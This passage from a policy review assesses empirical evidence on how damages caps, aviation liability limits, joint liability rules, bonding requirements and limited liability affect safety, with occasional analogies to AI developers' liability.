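Mello, Frakes, Blumenkranz and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies published between 1990 and November 2019. (Frakes is the researcher who also worked on the military hospitals and the national standard.) Most of the studies found no association between liability and the quality of care:

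| Outcome | Studies | No association | Limited or partial evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, including safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The rows add up to more than 37 because some studies measured several outcomes. Six studies looked at safety indicators or complications after surgery, the outcomes most like Black and Zabinski's. Mello and colleagues found limited evidence of an association in two of those six. They concluded that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care. Their search ended more than two years before Black and Zabinski's article appeared.

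In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial in the same issue of the medical journal JAMA, Sage and Underhill accepted this answer but questioned the method. They argued that pooling changes in the law with other measures of liability, such as claims and premiums, may have biased the findings toward no effect. Of the 37 studies, 21 measured liability at least partly by the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance, all of which can rise because care is bad.

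Even if lawsuits make hospitals safer, the hospitals with the most lawsuits may still have the most injuries, because injuries lead to lawsuits. A researcher who compares injuries with lawsuits could therefore find that more liability goes with worse care, or find no association if the two effects cancel out. Studies of changes in the law are less open to this problem, so they deserve more weight than a simple count of studies gives them.

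Courtemanche and Garuccio gave more weight to such studies. Of the 18 results for noneconomic caps in their tables on the quality of care, ten show no detectable change, five an improvement and three a deterioration. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, although Courtemanche and Garuccio state that the views in it are their own. Hospitals generally owe less under caps, so the measures behind the 18 results deserve a closer look.

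All five improvements are in outcomes other than preventable hospital injuries. Two are in accidental deaths in the general population, which Rubin and Shepherd studied together and Shepherd later studied alone. Two more, in timely prenatal care and fetal alcohol syndrome, come from a single study of pregnancies. The fifth, in the survival of bladder cancer patients, comes from a study that compared states with and without caps and did not follow changes in the law.

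The three deteriorations are in outcomes much closer to medical error: birth complications in Currie and MacLeod, hospital injuries in Black and Zabinski, and deaths from medical or surgical complications in a 2012 study by Anca Cotet. Several results for injuries and complications at birth are null, including Iizuka's. Frakes and Jena also found null results for caps, although the tables list only their findings on the standard of care.

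Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that a null result may mean that a cap had no effect, or only that the estimate was too imprecise to show one. If caps increase injuries and each of 18 studies has a 20% chance of detecting the increase, about 14 will report no effect, and a reviewer who counts results will conclude that caps are harmless. The statistically significant results may also be unreliable, because few of these studies correct for the bias from staggered adoption.

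Together, the studies make a large, general decline in the quality of care after caps unlikely. The evidence against a moderate rise in preventable injuries is much weaker, and the few researchers who found harm from caps mostly found it in such injuries. Courtemanche and Garuccio also caution against judging a reform by these outcomes alone, because abolishing malpractice liability might look beneficial on the measures in their review but would leave injured patients without compensation.

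### Why little of the threat reaches a doctor

Even in a state without a cap, a doctor's incentive depends on how much being careful lowers the chance of a claim. If a careless doctor faces a claim with probability q₁ and a careful one with probability q₀, and a claim costs the doctor C, then being careful saves

(q₁ − q₀) × C

Suppose a doctor has a 3% chance of facing a claim each year, or 2% if they are careful, and a claim costs them $50,000 in lost time, stress and damage to reputation. Being careful then saves the doctor an average of $500 a year, which is unlikely to change how anyone practices medicine.

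The gap between q₁ and q₀ is small for two reasons. Few injured patients sue, as Engstrom pointed out, which keeps q₁ low. Careful doctors also face claims, which raises q₀. According to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*, many invalid claims succeed, and the payment may depend more on the severity of the injury than on the quality of care. Sage and Underhill describe this as a problem of signal and noise, since lawsuits improve care only if doctors believe that good care prevents lawsuits.

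Currie and MacLeod note that a claim costs a doctor little because insurance pays the damages, and that a doctor can do little to lower the premium short of moving or changing specialty. The link between caps and premiums is also uncertain. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that most earlier studies found lower premiums after caps on noneconomic damages, but two of the three most recent studies found no effect.

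A lawsuit still harms a doctor in ways that insurance cannot cover. About 31% of US doctors have been sued for malpractice at some point, according to Courtemanche and Garuccio, and more than 70% of those suits ended without a payment. A suit takes time and causes distress even if the doctor wins. If the insurer pays, the payment is recorded in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals can search. A cap does little to reduce these harms once a doctor has been sued. It protects doctors mainly by making some lawsuits not worth bringing.

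Doctors also have to notice that the law has changed. Sage and Underhill write that doctors tend to know their state's law only partially, and that their beliefs about liability come largely from rumors, premiums and political campaigns. Currie and MacLeod's results on timing imply that obstetricians changed their practice in anticipation of court rulings, which is harder to accept if doctors' knowledge of the law is this limited.

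Insurance does not have to weaken the incentive this much. Whoever pays for injuries has a reason to monitor the people who cause them, and in many hospitals the payer is no longer an outside company. Sage and Underhill point to hospitals that fund their own claims and to captive insurers, which belong to the institutions they insure. Most US doctors now work for hospitals or large groups, which can look for patterns of error and change procedures in ways a doctor in private practice cannot. Sage and Underhill argue that managing risk across a whole organization ties liability more closely to quality than individual policies do. Mello and colleagues likewise support "enterprise liability", which would make the hospital primarily responsible for malpractice on its premises.

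The case for monitoring is based more on how these organizations work than on measured reductions in injuries. Still, it suggests caution in applying the null results to companies, because much of the research comes from a system in which doctors bought their own insurance. An AI developer that paid its own damages would be more like a self-insured hospital than an insured obstetrician.

For large claims, the doctor's insurance policy can limit the payout even without a damages cap. Suppose a patient suffers $3 million of harm, half of it noneconomic, and the doctor has a $1 million policy. A $250,000 cap on noneconomic damages reduces the award from $3 million to $1.75 million. But if the patient's lawyer settles for the policy limit, the patient receives $1 million with or without the cap.

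Claims seldom exceed a doctor's coverage, according to Currie and MacLeod, who cite research by Silver, Zeiler and colleagues on Texas claims closed between 1990 and 2003. This could mean that most claims are small, but policy limits are a likely reason why most of the Texas plaintiffs in Hyman, Black and Zeiler's study collected less than the verdict. Where doctors carry small policies, those policies effectively limit liability even in states without caps, so comparing states with and without caps doesn't show how doctors would behave if they had to pay for all the harm they caused.

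## Light aircraft, consumer products and accidental deaths

Unlike a patient, who can do little to prevent a surgical error, the owner of a light aircraft can do a great deal to prevent a crash. An owner who can make the manufacturer pay for the damage has less financial reason to be careful. Limiting manufacturers' liability could therefore make users more careful, but it could also make manufacturers less careful. The best evidence about users comes from the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, in which the US Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old.

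### A time limit on aircraft makers' liability

General aviation covers all civil flying outside the commercial airlines. Its planes last for decades, and until 1994 crash victims could sue over a plane built 40 years earlier. Rodriguez (2005), in *Tort Reform & GARA*, reports that manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1992. Annual sales fell from about 18,000 planes in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Beech, one of the three largest makers, studied 203 crashes and found that none was caused by a design or manufacturing defect, yet it spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. Beech had a stake in that finding, but if it was even roughly right, most of this cost did not depend on how well Beech built its planes, and so gave it little reason to build them better.

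The Act applies to aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not flying a scheduled service. Each replacement part starts its own 18-year period. Manufacturers remain liable if they knowingly hid relevant safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, or if the injured person was not aboard. For people aboard, the Act otherwise works like a damages cap of zero once the plane is 18 years old.

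A company designing a new plane still faces 18 years of possible claims. Later claims matter less to its budget anyway, because a dollar due in 18 years costs about 42 cents today at an interest rate of 5%, and about 18 cents at 10%. The Act probably weakened the incentive to design new planes safely, but by much less than abolishing liability would have.

### How pilots and owners responded

A change in liability usually affects how careful both the manufacturer and the owner are. If a crash does $200,000 of harm and the manufacturer pays a share s of it, the manufacturer loses s × $200,000 and the owner loses (1 − s) × $200,000. Raising s gives the manufacturer more reason to be careful and the owner less. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else bears the loss. When the manufacturer and the owner both adjust at once, a researcher who sees accidents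 rise or fall can't tell whose behavior was responsible.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to separate the two. When a plane turns 18, s drops to zero for the people on board, but the manufacturer settled the design long before, so a sudden change in accidents at that age should come from pilots and owners. They compared planes over and under 18, before and after the Act, while allowing for the gradual effects of aging. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* reports that the probability of a plane having an accident fell by 13.6%.

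In a 2008 working paper with the same title, Helland and Tabarrok had estimated the fall at about 11%, from roughly one accident a year for every 135 planes. Most of the fleet was already over 18 years old in 1994 and lost its coverage at once, so they also looked separately at planes that reached 18 in later years and found nearly the same fall. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the Act in 1987, they found no fall. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a drop of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant.

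Owners retired some of the affected planes, reducing the share still flying by about 5%. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by 67%, but that figure looks too large and comes from a survey that covered only two years after the Act.

Evidence on precautions is harder to get, because investigators record seat belt use and inspections only after an accident, and careful pilots have fewer accidents. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that investigators blamed on the weather alone, which should strike careful and careless pilots more evenly. In those accidents, crews of planes without coverage were more likely to be wearing seat belts and to have filed a flight plan. They were also 14.5% more likely to have had the plane inspected in the past year.

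The 13.6% is a fall in accidents per plane, not per hour flown, so some of it reflects planes that stayed on the ground. Helland and Tabarrok attribute most of the drop to modest changes in how much people flew and in what conditions. The reduction in harm is still real, but it came partly because owners gave up flights they would have liked to make.

If fear of death already deters pilots from the worst risks, the right to sue would probably affect minor accidents more than major ones. Only minor accidents declined in Helland and Tabarrok's working paper, but the estimated decline was close to 100%, and they did not put much weight on it. In the published version, both minor and major accidents declined if they involved no mechanical failure. That fits a change in pilots' behavior well, but the difference between the versions suggests that we cannot learn much from the data about which accidents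 the Act prevented.

The study provides little evidence about manufacturers. Its method depends on their being unable to change planes already built, so it can't show whether they would design less safe planes if they expected less liability. Manufacturers can still make old planes safer in other ways, such as warning owners about a part that tends to crack, and the study can't separate any decline in these efforts from the owners' response. Helland and Tabarrok caution that aviation is heavily regulated and that pilots have unusually good safety information, so users of other products may not respond in the same way. For AI developers, the finding is relevant where a customer can prevent the accident and would bear the loss if the developer did not. It doesn't apply to harm to strangers, because the Act did not restrict their claims.

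### Expensive new planes and an aging fleet

Liability can also affect safety through the price of new products. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that this happened in general aviation, where manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They argue that this increase cut sales of new planes by 90% and left people flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

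It is uncertain how much liability reduced aircraft sales. Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) points out that shipments began to fall sharply in 1980, several years before insurance premiums jumped. Fuel had become expensive and a recession followed. Shipments of recreational vehicles, another luxury that uses a lot of fuel, fell by 75% between 1978 and 1980. Changes to the tax code then made used planes a better buy. If lawsuits caused only part of the collapse in sales, they caused only part of the extra accidents that Nelson and Drews estimate.

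The industry's figures also overstate how much liability added to the price of a plane. Manufacturers put it at $70,000 or more by dividing their total liability costs by the number of new planes they delivered. Most of those costs came from planes already in service, so the figure would have risen sharply when sales fell even if lawsuits had stayed the same. A company owes money on its old planes whether or not it sells another, so in principle only the claims it expects on a new plane should raise that plane's price.

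*General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, shows that aircraft shipments recovered after 1994, tripling from 928 that year to 2,816 in 2000. The experts GAO consulted rated the Act the most important reason, but they also credited a growing economy and new ways of sharing ownership of business aircraft. The average price of a new piston-engine plane rose 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999, which is some evidence against the view that lower liability makes products cheaper.

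Still, the basic argument is sound that when a new product is safer than what people already use, raising its price or keeping it off the market can lead to more deaths. A chapter in the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes liability costs as the greatest obstacle to rebuilding the light aircraft industry, whose new planes could have been safer than the old ones. It is plausible that new aircraft are safer than those already in use, but nobody can assume the same of each new AI model.

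### State reforms and accidental deaths

Rubin and Shepherd looked for the same price effect across the economy. They point out that prices have to cover compensation for pain and suffering, which makes up about half of all damages, though few people would choose to insure against pain and suffering. Lower liability may also attract more doctors to a state, including the emergency physicians who keep accident victims alive.

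To test this, they compared death rates from accidents other than car crashes across US states from 1981 to 2000. States with a cap on noneconomic damages had 3.5% fewer such deaths than they would otherwise have had. Three other reforms were also followed by fewer deaths: limits on product liability, limits on the interest that accrues before a judgment, and a higher standard of proof for punitive damages.

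By contrast, Rubin and Shepherd found 4.7% more deaths after reforms to the collateral source rule. Under this rule, an injurer pays in full even if the victim's own insurer has already covered part of the loss. The reforms subtract the insurer's payment from what the injurer owes. If a victim has $100,000 in hospital bills and a health insurer has paid $80,000, the injurer owes $100,000 under the rule but $20,000 after the reform. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that the effect is harmful because some injurers end up paying nothing.

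They estimated that the reforms together led to about 24,000 fewer deaths over the period. They could not tell whether lower prices, more doctors or greater care by potential victims was responsible.

Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes limits on lawsuits, had attacked an earlier draft that put the figure at 14,222. In *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005), it objected that trials take years, so a reform could not change death rates within a year. This objection is weak, because a company can respond to a new law before anyone goes to trial. Its better objection was that the mix of accidental deaths had changed. Poisonings had grown from 9% to 28% of these deaths, and some of the fastest-growing causes rarely lead to lawsuits.

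Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, extended the data to 2004, removed drug overdoses, which had been rising steeply, and let each state follow its own long-term trend. They then estimated that caps on noneconomic damages had almost no effect on deaths. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a 2.7% decrease to a 2.1% increase, which excludes the decrease Rubin and Shepherd had estimated but not a small effect in either direction.

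Rubin and Shepherd had run a version with state trends themselves, as one of many checks, and most of their effects faded there too:

| Reform | Rubin and Shepherd, main estimate | Rubin and Shepherd, with state trends | Carvell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on noneconomic damages | −3.5% | −2.2% (borderline) | −0.3% (not significant) |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% (not significant) | Not estimated |
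| Limits on interest before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% (not significant) | Not estimated |
| Subtracting insurers' payments from awards | +4.7% | +3.5% | +4.4% (all collateral source reforms) |
| Limits on joint and several liability | +2.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −3.4% |

The 24,000 figure therefore deserves little confidence. The increase in deaths after collateral source reform is the only one of Rubin and Shepherd's main results that both studies clearly support, and it fits the ordinary theory that people who pay less for accidents take less care. But Carvell and colleagues found the increase mainly among people aged 65 and over, and it disappeared once a reform had been in force for four or five years.

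A further problem with the price mechanism is that medicines and many safety products have national prices, which, as Rubin and Shepherd acknowledge, a reform in one state would barely change. The supply of doctors does vary by state. But if extra doctors were saving accident victims, caps that apply only to medical malpractice should have reduced deaths, and Carvell and colleagues found little sign that they did.

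### When several parties share the blame

In many accidents, more than one party is at fault. Suppose a tenant falls down a staircase that an uninsured contractor built badly and the landlord never inspected. A jury puts the harm at $1 million and assigns 80% of the blame to the contractor and 20% to the landlord. Under joint and several liability, the tenant can collect the whole $1 million from the landlord. Most states have limited this rule, typically by making a defendant liable for the full amount only if it bears a minimum share of the blame, often 50%. Under a 50% threshold, the landlord owes $200,000, and the tenant may be unable to collect the rest from the contractor.

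Like a cap, such a limit reduces what the defendant with money has to pay. Yet Carvell and colleagues found that accidental deaths fell by 2.8% after states adopted one, or by 3.4% after accounting for other reforms.

They explain this by the other defendants' incentives. Under the old rule, a contractor with no money could expect the landlord to pay and had little reason to be careful. Under the new rule, the landlord can pay less by proving the contractor was at fault, so it has a reason to bring the contractor into the case. Even a contractor who can't pay damages may then have to give evidence and appear in court, which is unpleasant enough to encourage some care.

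In theory, dividing the bill could also make people less careful. To have the right incentive, each careless party should pay for the harm that its own carelessness added. Suppose a bad foundation does $1 million of harm and either the builder or the supervisor could have prevented it alone. Each one's carelessness made a difference of $1 million, so charging them $500,000 each is too little. Now suppose two mechanics work on different parts of an airplane, and a mistake by either will bring it down. If one has already made a mistake, the other's adds nothing, so $500,000 each is too much. An even split gives the right incentive when the harms add up, as when two careless hunters cause separate, equally severe wounds. Because real accidents include all of these situations, Carvell and colleagues treat the overall effect as an empirical question.

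Several details support their explanation. The reduction was about 2% in the first two years and more than 4% once a reform was over five years old, which fits people learning about the law slowly. It was similar for deaths outside hospitals, so better medical treatment is unlikely to be the cause. It appeared among young children and the elderly but not among adults of working age. Many of those adults' accidents happen on the job, where workers' compensation replaces most lawsuits. Deaths from car crashes and overdoses, which depend largely on other laws and causes, did not change.

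Currie and MacLeod had also found fewer preventable complications in childbirth after these reforms, and so did Iizuka, according to the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. But nobody observed the contractors and other minor defendants taking more care. Rubin and Shepherd, using similar data, found no significant effect on deaths.

If the explanation is right, safety depends on who pays as well as on the total paid. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* gives the usual rule of thumb that joint liability works best when one party can supervise the others, as a main contractor supervises subcontractors, while divided liability may be better when the parties act independently. This distinction also matters for proposals to make AI firms jointly liable for one another's accidents.

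### Caps and the market for safer devices

A company may invest in safety because its customers fear being sued, even if nobody can sue the company itself. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied this in medical devices. In their model, a doctor values a device at

b − r × C

where b is the benefit to the patient, r is the risk that using the device leads to a malpractice claim, and C is what a claim costs the doctor.

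Suppose the standard device has a benefit of $50,000 and a 10% risk of a claim, and a new one has a benefit of $49,000 and a 5% risk. If a claim costs the doctor $40,000, the standard device is worth $46,000 to the doctor and the new one $47,000, so the doctor switches. If a damages cap lowers the cost of a claim to $10,000, the values become $49,000 and $48,500, so the doctor keeps the standard device and the company that invented the safer one loses a customer.

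Liability can also discourage invention. Suppose a third device has a benefit of $52,000 and a 20% risk. If each claim costs the doctor $40,000, the device is worth only $44,000 to the doctor, who rejects it. If each claim costs $10,000, it is worth $50,000, and the doctor chooses it over the standard device. Critics of malpractice law have long warned of this "chilling effect", in which doctors avoid new treatments that would be better on the whole but are more likely to get them sued. A cap therefore reduces demand for some inventions and increases it for others.

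Galasso and Luo counted medical device patents by the inventor's home state from 1985 to 2005, a period in which 25 states changed their caps on noneconomic damages. States had about 14% fewer patents when a cap was in force, or roughly four fewer a year in a typical state. The drop was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopedics, and close to zero in dentistry and optics. Patents for other measuring instruments did not decline. On average, liability seems to have increased demand for new devices more than it reduced it.

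Galasso and Luo found that practicing doctors accounted for a sizable part of the decline. These doctors invent many devices and respond to the law where they work, so a cap in one state can affect inventors there even though companies sell devices nationwide.

Fewer patents need not mean less safety. In the example above, the device that doctors buy to protect themselves is slightly worse for patients. Galasso and Luo also found that the decline in patents was among inventions of middling quality. They found no significant effect on the most valuable inventions, judged by how often later patents cited them, perhaps because doctors adopt a major advance regardless of the law.

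### Manufacturers' own spending on safety

None of these researchers measured what a manufacturer spent on safety before and after a cap. Helland and Tabarrok studied planes whose makers could no longer redesign them. Galasso and Luo studied an industry in which federal law shields many makers from state lawsuits, so the caps affected the industry through doctors. Rubin and Shepherd, like Carvell and colleagues, counted deaths from many causes, most of which involve no defective product.

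Comparing states is also a poor way to detect the response of a manufacturer that sells one design nationwide. Courts usually apply the law of a state connected to the victim. If a state with 3% of the manufacturer's customers cuts damages in half, the manufacturer's expected liability falls by only about 1.5%, which gives it little reason to redesign a product.

The closest thing to direct evidence is a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which Galasso and Luo describe as the only earlier empirical work they know of on liability and innovation. It compared large firms in different industries between 1984 and 1987 and found that, on average, those with higher product liability costs spent a larger share of their revenue on research and development. This suggests that liability can push companies to improve their products. But the study did not examine caps, and companies can spend research money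 on improvements unrelated to safety, such as making a plane faster.

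## Firms that cannot pay: oil wells, polluting subsidiaries and fuel tanks

A judgment-proof firm's assets and insurance limit what it pays, much as a damages cap would. Studies of such oil drillers, chemical plants and gas stations are closer to the case of a large AI accident than the malpractice studies are, because the limit applies to the whole payment, not only to the part for pain and suffering.

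### How a lack of assets changes a firm's choices

In Shavell's 1986 analysis of judgment-proof injurers, a strictly liable firm with assets y adds care until one more dollar saves it only a dollar of expected payment, which happens where

−p′(x) × y = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in the probability of an accident from one more dollar of care. The socially optimal level of care satisfies the same condition with the full harm H in place of y. If y is smaller than H, the firm spends too little on care.

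Suppose the probability of an accident is 0.1/(1 + x), where x is spending on care in millions of dollars, and an accident does $90 million of harm. The best amount to spend on care is $2 million. A strictly liable firm with $90 million in assets spends that amount, a firm with $40 million spends $1 million, and a firm with $10 million or less spends nothing. Care rises with assets because each extra dollar at stake makes a little more care worthwhile.

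Under negligence, a firm compares the $2 million cost of meeting the legal standard with the cost of its cheapest careless option. For the firm with $40 million, that option costs $3 million ($1 million of care plus a 5% chance of losing $40 million), so the firm meets the standard. The two options cost the same when assets are $22.5 million. Below that level, the firm ignores the standard and spends only what it would under strict liability, at most $500,000. Spending on care therefore jumps from $500,000 to $2 million when assets reach $22.5 million, and stays at $2 million for richer firms.

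Like a cap, a lack of assets leads strictly liable firms to do too much of the risky activity. The firm with $40 million in assets pays only $3 million to operate, so it will accept any project worth more than that, even though the true cost, including harm that victims would have to bear, is $5.5 million. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility would not have to pay for most of it.

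Such firms also have little reason to insure. If an injurer with assets of $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium pays for losses that victims would otherwise have borne. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average profit buys no insurance. A more cautious owner buys it only if the firm's assets exceed a certain level, so the firms least able to pay for an accident are also the least likely to be insured.

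### When care costs money or only limits the damage

Shavell treats care as effort that does not use up the firm's assets. If care costs money, the firm has less left to lose in an accident. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, a 1990 article by T. Randolph Beard, showed that in this case a firm at risk of bankruptcy may even spend more on care than is best for society.

If an accident would take everything the firm has, its expected wealth is

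(1 − p(x)) × (y − x)

A dollar of care costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars on average, where p(x) is the chance of an accident when the firm spends x on care, because after an accident that dollar would have gone to the victims anyway. Suppose the chance of an accident is 30%, the harm is $100 million, and the firm has $80 million left after paying for care. Cutting the chance by one percentage point is worth $1 million to society and $800,000 to the firm. But each dollar of care costs the firm only 70 cents on average, so it will spend up to about $1.14 million on the cut.

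The effect almost disappears for rare accidents. If the chance of an accident is one in a thousand, a dollar of care costs the firm 99.9 cents, and only a firm whose assets nearly equal the harm would overspend on care. In a footnote, Shavell dismissed the effect as unimportant, and he was right about rare, severe harm.

It matters more whether care makes accidents less likely or less severe. As with a cap, the firm with $40 million gains from reducing the harm only if it can bring it below $40 million, so it will tend to take a drastic measure or none.

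### Texas oil and gas wells

At the end of an oil or gas well's life, the operator must plug it to keep methane and contaminated fluids from escaping. Plugging brings in no revenue, so an operator that is about to go out of business has a financial incentive to leave its wells unplugged. Regulators call the wells left behind "orphan wells."

With a bond, a bonding company or insurer charges the operator a fee and promises to pay the state a fixed sum if the operator fails to clean up. Unlike an ordinary insurer, the bond's issuer can usually demand repayment from the operator, so the operator stays responsible for as long as it has any assets.

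Texas had required bonds from some operators since the early 1990s, and a law passed in June 2001 extended the requirement to all of them. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses this change to study how firms behave when bankruptcy protects them less. Most of the firms were very small, and three-fifths had annual revenue of about $250,000 or less. Each had to post its bond when it renewed its yearly license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare firms that already had a bond with similar firms that did not yet need one.

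Many small operators left the industry. Boomhower's online appendix shows that 9.2% of operators went out of business in the year before the requirement took effect, 14.9% in the year it took effect, and 5.5% in the year after. The rate rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of firms and stayed at about 7% among the largest fifth.

Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed also cut output by about 5% once they had to post a bond, while license renewals in other years had no measurable effect. The smallest 60% of firms transferred 15.6% of their leases (the plots on which a firm may drill) to new operators during the year of the change, compared with 9.0% in the years around it. For their best leases, the rate rose from 3.9% to 12.8%.

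Safety and clean-up improved by more than these shifts in production might suggest:

| Outcome in Texas | Change after the bond law |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among firms leaving the industry | −65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | −24% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig | −69% |

The reduction came from more care, less drilling, and a change in who did the drilling. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), some small drillers improved their practices and many cut production, while those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The rest had come from expensive wells that may have done more harm than good. Boomhower's results therefore do not measure how much more careful a given firm becomes when it has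 more to lose.

The main weakness of the environmental results is that they compare one state before and after a single law. Boomhower checked every other rule the Railroad Commission changed in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. Adding Louisiana as a comparison state left the effect on orphan wells about the same, but reduced the estimated fall in blowouts from 66% to 51%. The fall in violations is only borderline significant, though it is reassuring that it occurred at small firms and not at large ones. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to operators, so it is unclear whether small firms were responsible for the fall in blowouts.

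The rush of firms leaving before the deadline probably explains little of the decline in orphan wells. Those firms may have abandoned an unusual number of wells, which would make the period before the requirement look worse than normal, but the estimate hardly changes when the comparison extends from one year on either side of the deadline to five.

### Bonds that are too small and wells that move to weaker firms

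Bonds are often much smaller than the cost they are supposed to cover. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), an operator on federal land can cover all its wells in a state with a minimum bond of $500,000, while plugging a well and restoring the surface costs $71,000 on average, so the bond pays for about seven wells. An operator with 100 wells and the minimum bond would leave the public with a bill of about $6.6 million if it disappeared. The government can demand a larger bond from riskier operators. *Managing Environmental Liability*, which evaluated bonding in 13 states, found that in 11 of them the required bonds were less than the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

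Texas's experience shows that a bond can make a difference without covering every cost. One likely reason is that a bonding company's fee depends on the operator's finances and safety record, which can price the worst operators out of the industry. The fee also includes the cost of assessing each operator, which can drive out a few small firms whose wells are worth running.

Without a large enough bond, wells tend to move to smaller firms. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed sales of wells between companies in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas. Low-earning wells were especially likely to be sold, and their buyers tended to have lower revenue. After a sale, the wells produced about as much as similar wells but were less likely to be plugged.

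Production was much the same after a sale. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that small firms buy old wells because they can run them more cheaply, since such buyers would be expected to get more out of the wells. But sellers might still be getting rid of wells in poor condition, which would be harder to plug whoever owned them.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026) describes Diversified Energy, which owned roughly 68,000 wells and had a market value of $1.14 billion, or about $17,000 per well. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts typical plugging costs at $20,000 to $180,000 per well. The comparison is rough, because the share price already reflects some of the expected clean-up costs and most of the wells will not need plugging for years. Still, it suggests that even a fairly large public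 company may be unable to meet all its obligations.

The same article points out that regulators enforce the rules leniently against companies in this position, because strict enforcement may push a weak firm into liquidation and leave taxpayers to clean up its wells. Firms also keep nearly worthless wells running to postpone the clean-up. A lack of assets can therefore weaken regulation as well as liability, so one may not make up for the other.

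### Subsidiaries whose parents no longer had to pay

A large company can limit its potential losses by putting a dangerous plant in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent normally loses only what it invested. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) examines whether plants pollute more when courts strengthen this protection.

The setting is the 1980 Superfund law, under which the US Environmental Protection Agency can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. A clean-up costs $43 million on average and can bankrupt the company responsible. Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's clean-up. In some regions, the parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In others, it was liable only if it had abused the corporate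 form, for example to commit fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*. After that, a parent that had not abused the corporate form was liable only if it had itself operated the polluting facility.

The sample covered plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. The ruling reduced parents' liability in about half the sample and changed little in the rest. Using difference-in-differences, Akey and Appel compared each affected plant with others that had the same parent or used the same chemicals but were in regions where parents already had strong protection. Ground pollution, the main kind Superfund covers, rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants.

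The plants took fewer steps to prevent pollution, but they did not produce more or hire more people. Improvements to the production process, such as better equipment or reaction conditions, became 15% to 17% less common, while changes to routine practices such as record-keeping did not decline. Akey and Appel counted these steps but did not measure their cost, so the size of any cut in spending is unknown. Still, the results clearly point to a change in care rather than in activity, so the study is the most direct evidence so far that companies, as distinct from doctors or pilots, cut back on precautions when they have less to lose.

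The differences between firms also fit the theory. The increase in pollution came from subsidiaries with poor credit, whose parents might have had to step in, and it was larger where the parent was itself close to financial distress. After the ruling, the share of affected subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. One possible reason is that parents started to leave less money in them, which would mean that some subsidiaries became judgment-proof partly by design.

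The most serious challenge is that the ruling affected whole regions at once, and there were only eleven regions. Something else that happened in the affected regions after 1998 could have raised pollution. Akey and Appel answer this well by showing that pollution did not rise at plants without a parent company in the same regions, which faced the same local conditions. The result also held when they dropped each region in turn, and when they compared only neighboring states on either side of a regional boundary.

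The exact percentage is less certain. More than four-fifths of the records show no ground pollution, and the statistical method combines plants that started to pollute with plants that polluted more. The companies also report their own emissions. Before the ruling, the affected plants were improving their processes more often than the others, so part of the later decline could be a return to a normal level.

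### Moving hazardous work to small firms

Selling a dangerous operation can protect a company better than putting it in a subsidiary. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this for hazards such as toxic substances that make workers ill many years after exposure. A company can use that delay by handing the dangerous step in production to a small independent firm, which may have few assets, or may no longer exist, by the time the workers fall ill.

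Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s made such claims a greater threat. Ringleb and Wiggins studied the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, and their later book chapter links the legal changes to substantial changes in the entry of small corporations into risky industries. They describe a change in who does the dangerous work. The amount of work need not change, but it could become less safe because the new owner has less to lose.

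The evidence is indirect, because a count of new firms doesn't show which tasks moved or whether more workers became ill. Small firms may also have entered these industries in the 1970s for unrelated reasons, such as new technology or regulations that were less strict for small employers.

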